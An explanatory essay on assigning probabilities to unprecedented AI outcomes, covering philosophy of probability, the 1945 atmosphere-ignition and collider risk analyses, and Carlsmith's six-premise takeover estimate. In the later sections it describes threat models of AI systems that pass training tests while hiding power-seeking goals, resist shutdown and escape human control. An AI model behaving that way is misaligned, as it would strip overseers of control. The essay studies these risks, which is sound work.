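# Whether and How to Give Numerical Probabilities for Unprecedented AI Outcomes

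## What a probability means for an event that has never happened

Researchers, company executives and government advisers give probabilities for outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI) that have never happened. One may give a 10% chance that AI kills everyone this century, another may give less than 1%, and a third may refuse to answer. Such a number is informally called p(doom), and people who quote one often have different disasters and deadlines in mind. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of millions of houses. There is no similar record of past centuries with superhuman AI, so it is harder to say what a p(doom) means and what could show it to be wrong.

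### The outcomes

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody can reliably correct them or switch them off. The worry behind most p(doom) figures is that someone will build a superintelligent system without having aligned it, and people will lose control of it.

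Extinction is the death of every human being. A global catastrophe, as the forecasting panels in later sections use the term, is the death of at least 10% of humanity within about five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. Disempowerment means that humans live on but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them, and it need not kill anyone. Someone who expects machines to take over governments and companies while keeping people comfortable should give a high probability for disempowerment and a low one for extinction. A sudden extinction would also be a global catastrophe, so nobody can consistently consider sudden extinction more likely than global catastrophe.

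Deadlines matter as much as definitions. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.2% in every year, given that it has not happened yet, should with the same beliefs say about 2% for the next ten years and about 14% for the period up to 2100.

### Frequency and credence

People use "probability" in two senses without always distinguishing them. The first is long-run frequency. In this sense, a coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of a long series of tosses land heads. The second is credence, one person's degree of belief in a claim. Credence can apply to a single event, as when someone is 50% confident that a friend has already left the house.

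Defining probability as frequency is difficult for one-off events. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) examines the simplest version, which defines probability as the proportion of actual cases. A coin tossed only once would then have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it was, and a coin never tossed would have no probability of heads at all. Richard von Mises, who developed a more careful frequency theory, accepted that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". One possible response is to imagine endless repetitions of the event. For AI, that would mean rerunning the century many thousands of times and counting the runs that end badly, but it is hard to say what should stay fixed from run to run.

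Physicists can give chances for single events. In Hájek's example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. But that figure comes from a theory that physicists have tested on enormous numbers of atoms, and no comparable theory covers AI companies, governments and machines that do not exist yet. A p(doom) is therefore a credence, which describes how confident somebody is.

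The formal rules alone exclude very few credences, but that doesn't mean any credence is as good as any other. Hájek points out that the most permissive theory would let a reader be certain that the sentence in front of them rules the universe, as long as their other beliefs fitted. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, therefore hold that evidence supports a claim to a degree that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Frank Ramsey, arguing against an earlier version of this idea in 1926, said that he could not perceive these relations of support and that other people disagreed about them. Disputes over p(doom) are often similar, with two people reading the same arguments and disagreeing about how much support they provide.

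### Turning a belief into a number

Bets can measure a person's credence in an event. If someone would be equally happy to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, their credence is 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 against. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky uses an imaginary ticket of this kind to find numbers for questions with little data. Asked whether fully self-driving cars will be on sale by 2030, he notices that he would never pay $80 for the ticket or sell it for $20. His credence is therefore between 20% and 80%, and he takes 50% as a starting point for further work.

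Betting prices can also expose an inconsistency. Suppose a person puts 20% on one event, 20% on a second event that cannot happen if the first does, and only 30% on "one or the other". If each ticket pays $100, an opponent can buy the "one or the other" ticket from them for $30 and sell them the two separate tickets for $20 each. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses $10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the guaranteed loss is the basis of the best-known argument that credences should obey the rules of probability.

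A person who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for the bet, whether or not anyone places it.

Many AI estimates use conditional probability, the chance of one event assuming another has happened. In symbols, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). For a fair die, the chance of rolling a 1 given that the roll is odd is 1/3. Two people might both put 5% on an AI catastrophe by 2050 and both think that only superintelligence could cause one. The first gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving early enough to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and puts 10% on catastrophe if it arrives by then. The second puts 10% on its arrival and 50% on catastrophe if it arrives. If superintelligence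 then arrives well before 2050, the first should raise their estimate to about 10% and the second to about 50%.

Where there are past cases, a forecaster can start from a reference class, the set of cases whose record serves as a guide, but every event belongs to many such sets. Hájek asks for his own chance of living to 80 and finds one answer for males and another for non-smokers. If 55% of men in some country reach 80 and 68% of men there who have never smoked do (both figures are invented), a man who has never smoked will probably prefer the second figure because it uses more of what he knows. Forecasters can't refine the class so easily for advanced AI. It looks safe when compared with earlier inventions, none of which has ended humanity, but much less safe when compared with cases in which a more capable species or society met a weaker one. The estimate depends mostly on the choice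 of class, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle that choice.

Evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2 and 1% is about −4.6. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds 2.3, whatever probability a person started with. It raises a probability of 50% to 91%, but raises 1% only to about 9%. Percentage points are therefore a misleading measure of evidence near zero. Going from 50% to 51% requires an increase of 0.04 in log-odds, while going from 0.1% to 1%, also about one percentage point, requires an increase of 2.3, which is more than fifty times as much evidence.

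### What could show a number to be wrong

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as she says they will. If she gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen. Karnofsky reports that most people begin badly overconfident and that training corrects this fairly quickly. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, whose yearly public predictions, on topics from world events to his own life, have been well calibrated. Very low probabilities take far longer to check. If someone correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens.

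A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Scoring rules, which grade a probability once the outcome is known, also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

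| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Logarithmic score, no event | Logarithmic score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% and reports 10% expects a Brier score of 0.090; reporting 1% instead worsens the expected score to about 0.098. The rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the event happens, a forecaster who said one in a million gets nearly the same Brier score as one who said 1%, because the score cannot exceed 1. Under the logarithmic rule, the first scores 13.8 and the second 4.6.

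A single unprecedented event, though, provides very little evidence for grading forecasters. Suppose one forecaster says 1%, another says 10%, and the event does not occur. The first gave a probability of 0.99 to this outcome and the second gave 0.90, so the outcome favours the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An observer who had trusted them equally should now put 52.4% on the first being the better guide, up from 50%. It would take about 25 independent questions of the same kind, all ending without the event, to reach odds of 10 to 1. If the event does happen, a single case favours the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to use that evidence.

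### Counting the years without a disaster

Laplace's rule of succession seems to give a probability for an event even when there is no record of it happening. Zabell (1989) sets out its assumptions: the trials are independent, each has the same unknown chance p of success, and before any trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next is then (r+1)/(n+2). Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. According to the philosopher John D. Norton, Laplace took recorded history to be five thousand years, or about 1.8 million days, and from the unbroken run of sunrises put the odds of another at about 1.8 million to 1.

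For something that has never happened, r is 0 and the formula becomes 1/(n+2). If we count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of AI its name, there have been about 70 years without an AI catastrophe, so the chance of one in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance is 1/6, or 17%, if we count only the four years since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, on the theory that earlier programs could not have caused a catastrophe.

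The length of a trial matters too. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online discussion of when AI might match human abilities, includes the remark that a trial of one day, one year or thirty years gives very different results in the early years of an effort. Before any trials have taken place, Laplace's rule gives a probability of k/(k+1) for at least one success in the next k trials. Over the first thirty years of a new field, that is 50% if the whole period is one trial, 97% if each year is a trial, and 99.99% if each day is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a modification to address a problem with applying the rule naively to past events.

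*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the problem to the starting assumption, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance on the first trial. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), replaces that 50% with a figure drawn from common sense and comparable cases. AGI is roughly a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model counts each calendar year as one attempt at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, if the first-trial probability is f, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 1/f). Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule, while setting it to 1/300 lowers the 1.4% above to 0.27%.

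Seventy years without the event lower the estimate, but it still depends heavily on f, which is a judgement. The assumption of a constant chance also fits AI poorly, because the systems of 2026 differ from those of 1956.

### Refusing the single number

Some economists and philosophers conclude that events like these have no numerical probability. John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, and that this relation often has no numerical value. In passages that appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief, he added that for some pairs of probabilities, nobody can say even which is larger. In the same year, the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can work them out from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where the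 situation is too nearly unique for that. Insurers can price risk, but Knight thought business profit was largely the reward for bearing uncertainty.

*Probabilities Without Measurements*, by Vaden Masrani, makes a more recent argument of this type, borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper. Masrani argues that human history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history, even by saying "X has a 10% chance". Masrani exempts conditional claims such as "if Y happens, X will". The premise about discoveries is hard to deny, but the conclusion seems too strong, because a person who cannot describe next year's inventions can still have good reason to think one outcome more likely than another.

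The usual objection to Keynes and Knight is that people have to make decisions even when they have no basis for a probability. A government that could spend $1 billion to prevent a possible loss of $1 trillion must either spend it or not, and if money is all that counts, spending makes sense only when the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. On this view, people who decline to give a probability still act on one. The objection proves less than its supporters sometimes claim, because the government's choice implies only that its probability is above or below 0.1%, not whether it is 0.2% or 20%.

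That gap leaves room for imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The standard motivating case is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of odds fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. If the set includes probabilities for blue ranging from 0 to 2/3, the pattern can be explained as a dislike of unknown odds.

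Critics reply that ranges respond poorly to evidence. If a person begins with the full range from 0 to 100%, no ordinary evidence will ever narrow it, a problem called belief inertia. Narrower ranges do move. Evidence that favours a claim by 10 to 1 takes a range of 1% to 50% up to about 9% to 91%, which looks less precise but has the same width on the log-odds scale. Critics also object to dilation, in which learning something turns a precise belief into a vague one. In Roger White's example, a person knows nothing about whether a statement X is true. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, covers the heads and tails markings, and tosses the coin. It lands with "X" up. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if X is true, so the person's belief in heads spreads from 50% to match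 their total ignorance about X. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, answer that similar losses of opinion arise under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is a weak reason to reject ranges in particular.

The objection about decisions is the most serious in practice. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1%, a regulator who puts that chance between 0.1% and 20% cannot tell whether to take it. Bradley regards this as a virtue, because the evidence sometimes does not settle which option is better, but the regulator still has to choose one.

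### Acting on credences anyway

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the term "Bayesian mindset" for the habit of writing down a best-guess probability and acting on it, even when its only source is intuition. His simplest example is $10 travel insurance. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he will use it to recover a $500 air fare, so it is worth $5 to him and he should not buy it. For larger questions, he first turns a vague opinion into something observable, so that "this bill is bad for America" becomes a claim about recession, inflation or a debt crisis within two years. He then gives each outcome a probability and asks how much it matters. One attraction is that two people who disagree can find out whether they differ about facts or values. The habit is common among effective altruists, who try to find how to do the most good with limited resources, and in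 the overlapping rationalist community.

He recommends the method with reservations. He says there is a large gulf between the theorems about ideal decision-makers and the practice of real people guessing at numbers, which has little track record. He also describes "modesty probabilities", the 1% or 10% that people often give to something that feels almost impossible to them, because they do not trust themselves to go lower. Another person may reach the same 10% after months of work on a detailed argument, and readers cannot tell from the number alone how it was reached.

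## Calculating the odds of a physical disaster: the 1945 atomic test and the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists have had to work out whether their own experiments might destroy the Earth, first with the atomic bomb and later with large particle colliders. They had never seen such a disaster, but they could calculate from theories they had already tested in the laboratory. Calculation seems a firmer basis for a probability than intuition or a run of years without a disaster, but people still disagree about which numbers, if any, these calculations justified.

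### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Early in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, one of its physicists, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, and the enormous heat this releases might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, or join together. Their fusion would release more heat, which could make the nitrogen around them fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, described the episode in an interview that the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. By Bethe's account, J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, in 1942. Bethe meanwhile calculated that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely".

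A fire of this kind can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that little of it remains to keep the reaction going. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a report dated 1946, the year after the test, although Konopinski had already worked on the problem at Los Alamos during the war. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately overestimated the danger. For instance, nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so in one version of the calculation they assumed that every collision caused a reaction.

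Even on these assumptions, they found that energy losses exceed gains at every temperature, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter, reaching low single figures near 10 million electronvolts, or about 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees. Heating enough air to the dangerous range would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the authors expected more energy to be lost, because radiation crossing so much hot air would draw more energy out of the electrons.

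The report therefore established a safety margin but did not give the probability of a disaster. A safety factor of 2 means that, under the report's assumptions, the air loses energy twice as fast as it gains it. Similarly, an engineer who designs a bridge for three times its expected load has not calculated the chance that it will fall. Calculating a probability would have required estimating how likely it was that the true rates differed from the assumed ones by enough to eliminate that margin.

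In a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, Bethe wrote that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded, and ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1946 Bethe himself had allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong on some point that mattered. He also offered a partly independent check. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres reach about 20 million degrees. If the nuclei of these elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up.

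### Compton's three in a million

The number usually attached to this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton, published in 1959 in the Sunday newspaper supplement *The American Weekly*. In a passage reproduced by Inside Science, Buck wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporize the Earth. She added that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". In this earliest text, three in a million is the highest risk Compton would accept, and Buck reported only that the calculated risk was slightly lower.

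Later writers changed both the figure and its meaning. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley cited it as the probability the scientists had found. Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of three in a million. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball returns to Buck's version and treats the figure as a limit. Ball also doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and said Compton had never seen the calculations.

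Even Buck's version is hard to reconcile with the physics, because comparing energy gains and losses gives a ratio, and it is unclear how anyone could have turned it into a probability just under three in a million. In an interview recorded by the archive Web of Stories, Teller said that postwar measurements and calculations had improved "our assurance of one in a million" to no chance at all, or "one in many trillions". He seems to have meant both numbers as figures of speech.

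Three in a million is easier to understand as a limit, because Compton could have chosen it without calculating the risk. He would only have had to decide what risk was worth taking to get the bomb before Germany did. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

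### The colliders

A particle collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Critics feared three kinds of disaster from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and from the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. A collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state in which nothing could live. It might also create a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself, or a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

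Physicists replied that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, often with more energy than any human machine can produce, and these bodies are still there. The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray collision usually flies off at high speed, whereas debris from a collider could move slowly enough to settle in the Earth. Dar, De Rujula and a colleague allowed for this in a 1999 analysis and estimated the risk from strange matter at below two in a billion per year of RHIC's operation.

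*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, any observers would be living on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone cannot show that the danger is small. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect using a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

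Most of the worry about the LHC concerned black holes, which Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed in 2008. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford.

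### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

A figure like Mangano's gives the chance of disaster if the physics and the calculations are right. Ord and colleagues argue that people who must decide whether to switch on the machine need the overall chance, which includes the possibility of a mistake. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

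Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

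Ord and colleagues defend the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw with evidence about how often experts make mistakes. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. The 1999 analysis of RHIC took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

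They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation may contain a mistake, like the one that lost a Mars probe in 1999, when two pieces of software used different units. The model may leave out something that the theory covers. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected what one form of lithium would add. Or the theory may be incomplete. When Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, nobody knew about heating from radioactivity. Castle Bravo is a reason not to treat the atmospheric calculation as infallible, since its designers were also Los Alamos physicists working on a dangerous experiment. But their yield estimate was off by about a factor of two or three, and an error of that size could not have brought the air around the first bomb anywhere near ignition.

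The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the overall chance of disaster depends heavily on it. The table varies this number while keeping the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
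| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Most machines with flawed safety arguments are probably safe. For example, when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the safety argument for RHIC, their upper limit on the risk was about 2,000 times lower than the one in the 1999 analysis.

Ord and colleagues concede that few people have any real idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, but they argue that the burden of proof lies on those who want to run the experiment. If society would accept an expected loss of no more than 1,000 lives from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall risk would have to be below about 0.00000015. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a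 figure that low without a substantive argument, and they called for more analysis before anyone relied on the LHC safety report alone. The LHC began operating that year and has not destroyed the Earth, but that is hardly any help in judging whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

Critics could object that this reasoning forbids every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that even if their method has only a 10% chance of being right, the one in a billion estimate rises to about one in 10 million.

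### Yudkowsky's objection to invented inputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about superintelligent AI, heard a version of the argument at a conference in 2008. The speaker gave at least a one in 1,000 chance that the LHC paper contained an error and, if it did, at least a one in 1,000 chance that the LHC would destroy the world. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky accepts that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knows what would follow if they were, but he objects to putting numbers on these doubts. "Numbers should come from numbers," he writes, meaning that people should not produce what looks like a numerical probability through a non-numerical process, such as consulting a feeling.

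Yudkowsky objects to invented figures for several reasons. They give shaky reasoning an air of authority. They also keep attention on a single machine, when the real question is whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety nobody can prove with certainty. People who consider that general rule are more likely to remember past cases and notice the rule's drawbacks. The figures also make it seem that one more physics paper could change the decision. Yudkowsky thinks this is an illusion, because "maybe the analysis is wrong" applies equally to the next paper. He suspected that the speaker and co-authors would have offered the same numbers whatever physicists had published, and gave that suspicion a probability of 75%. One commenter replied that the 75% was informative, because without it they would have thought him more certain.

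His claim about new papers is only partly right. No paper can reduce the doubt to zero, but a new argument with different weak points can reduce it a great deal. If each of the three layers in the LHC argument had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same physicists wrote them and they share some theory, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

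Yudkowsky also admits an inconsistency in his own views. A device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the LHC. Yet he does not think he could make a million statements as secure as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He leaves this conflict in place until he can see which change would make him more accurate, because accuracy matters more to him than consistency. Similarly, a fielder does better to catch a ball than to work out a probability for every spot where it might land.

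Several commenters on the essay preferred a rough calculation to intuition alone. One pointed out that people are bad at multiplying in their heads. Someone who vaguely senses that the physicists may have erred, and that an error could be fatal, will probably fear the LHC more than the product of the two probabilities justifies, so it is better to guess the two probabilities and multiply them than to guess the answer directly. Another commenter advised making up a number and revising it as soon as it conflicted with one's other numbers, because the exercise exposes mistakes, but saw anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, as the main danger.

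The commenters are right that writing down the inputs helps, if only because it shows where two people disagree. In the collider calculation, researchers can roughly check the chance that a scientific argument is flawed against retractions and known errors, so that input meets Yudkowsky's test that numbers should come from numbers. But nobody has a comparable record for the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A rough calculation is most useful here for showing how low that second probability must be before the experiment is worth running.

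### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Tegmark, by then a leading campaigner on AI safety, asked AI companies to follow the example of the physicists of 1945. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, the Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%. He said that it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it", and that if several of them calculated the figure and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for international safety rules.

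The 1945 test is a weaker precedent for calculating odds than the name "Compton constant" suggests. The physicists compared two rates of energy flow and found a wide margin between them. The Guardian instead repeats the story that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The physicists could make their comparison because they knew which process they feared and which quantities controlled it. When they didn't know a quantity, they could often set an upper limit on it, and they could partly check their work against the stars.

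For AI, no equation relates a system's abilities and training to the chance that people will keep control of it, and nobody has found a quantity that would guarantee safety if kept below some level. This lack of theory is a central reason why the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. Experiments on existing systems supply evidence, but using them to predict the behaviour of a superintelligent system means extrapolating from weaker systems to a stronger one. Bethe largely avoided this difficulty. He was confident partly because the particles heated by a bomb have less energy than those physicists already used in the laboratory, and he warned against extrapolating to higher energies, "where new phenomena will certainly come in". AI also lacks a record of earlier cases like the one cosmic rays provide for the collider.

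*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from ordinary engineering only in degree. Engineers had no large statistical trials to support them when they warned against the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart. Risk managers often must use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to act on expert warnings about AI, but a weaker reason to call the resulting estimate a calculation, since the shuttle engineers had seals from earlier flights to inspect, while nobody has examined a superintelligent system.

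Suppose a company calculates a 0.1% chance of losing control, gives its method a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks the chance would be 10% if the method is unsound (all three figures are invented). The formula for model uncertainty then gives an overall chance of about 5%, nearly all of it from the 10%, which the company did not calculate. If the company had calculated 90% instead of 0.1%, the same doubts would lower the overall chance to 50%. At the colliders, doubt about the argument could only raise a tiny estimate, but for AI it can move an estimate a long way in either direction. A company that answered Tegmark's request today would therefore mostly be reporting what its staff believe.

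## Multiplying the steps: Carlsmith's estimate of an AI takeover

A forecaster can estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI by splitting the question into smaller ones, stating a credence for each, and multiplying them. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He asks how likely AI systems seeking power for themselves are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity's permanent disempowerment would probably count as one.

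### The six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans to reach goals and carry them out. They understand, reasonably accurately, what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no risk of a shutdown, so an APS system with the wrong goals could have a reason to take power from humans and resist attempts to take it back.

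Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
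| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the first figure on his own expectations about AI progress and on other research at Open Philanthropy, and he does not argue for it in detail. He sets the second at 80% because planning and awareness seem useful for many jobs, although collections of narrower programs might do those jobs instead.

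The third premise depends on how developers train AI. They select systems that behave well in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals, so a system could pass every test and still seek power later. But Carlsmith thinks that testing may expose most such systems, and that training against visible power-seeking may do much to prevent it. Smaller accidents could also alert people before the damage reached $1 trillion, but he expects the least careful developers to take risks and their competitors to follow. Damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less than the loss of all human power, which is why he gives the fifth premise only 40%.

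He rounds the product to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six premises, such as one by a system built out of scientific curiosity. He warns that the figures are unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low or high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. He gave numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would tell readers less. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for invited reviewers, gives the same reason for requesting rough probabilities.

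### The revision and the reviewers

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. In the note, he did not explain the change or give new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress might have led him to raise his figure for the first premise, but even a 100% chance of affordable APS systems would raise the product only to 7.9%. So he must have raised a later figure, or his allowance for takeovers outside the six premises.

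In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, put the same risk at 1%. Carlsmith wrote that their arguments had not persuaded him much, and that he had already allowed for thoughtful people having lower estimates than his. But their estimate, along with similar evidence from other forecasters and from financial markets, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

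Twelve invited reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, also gave estimates. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of nearly four million, and half are 2% or lower. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

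| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

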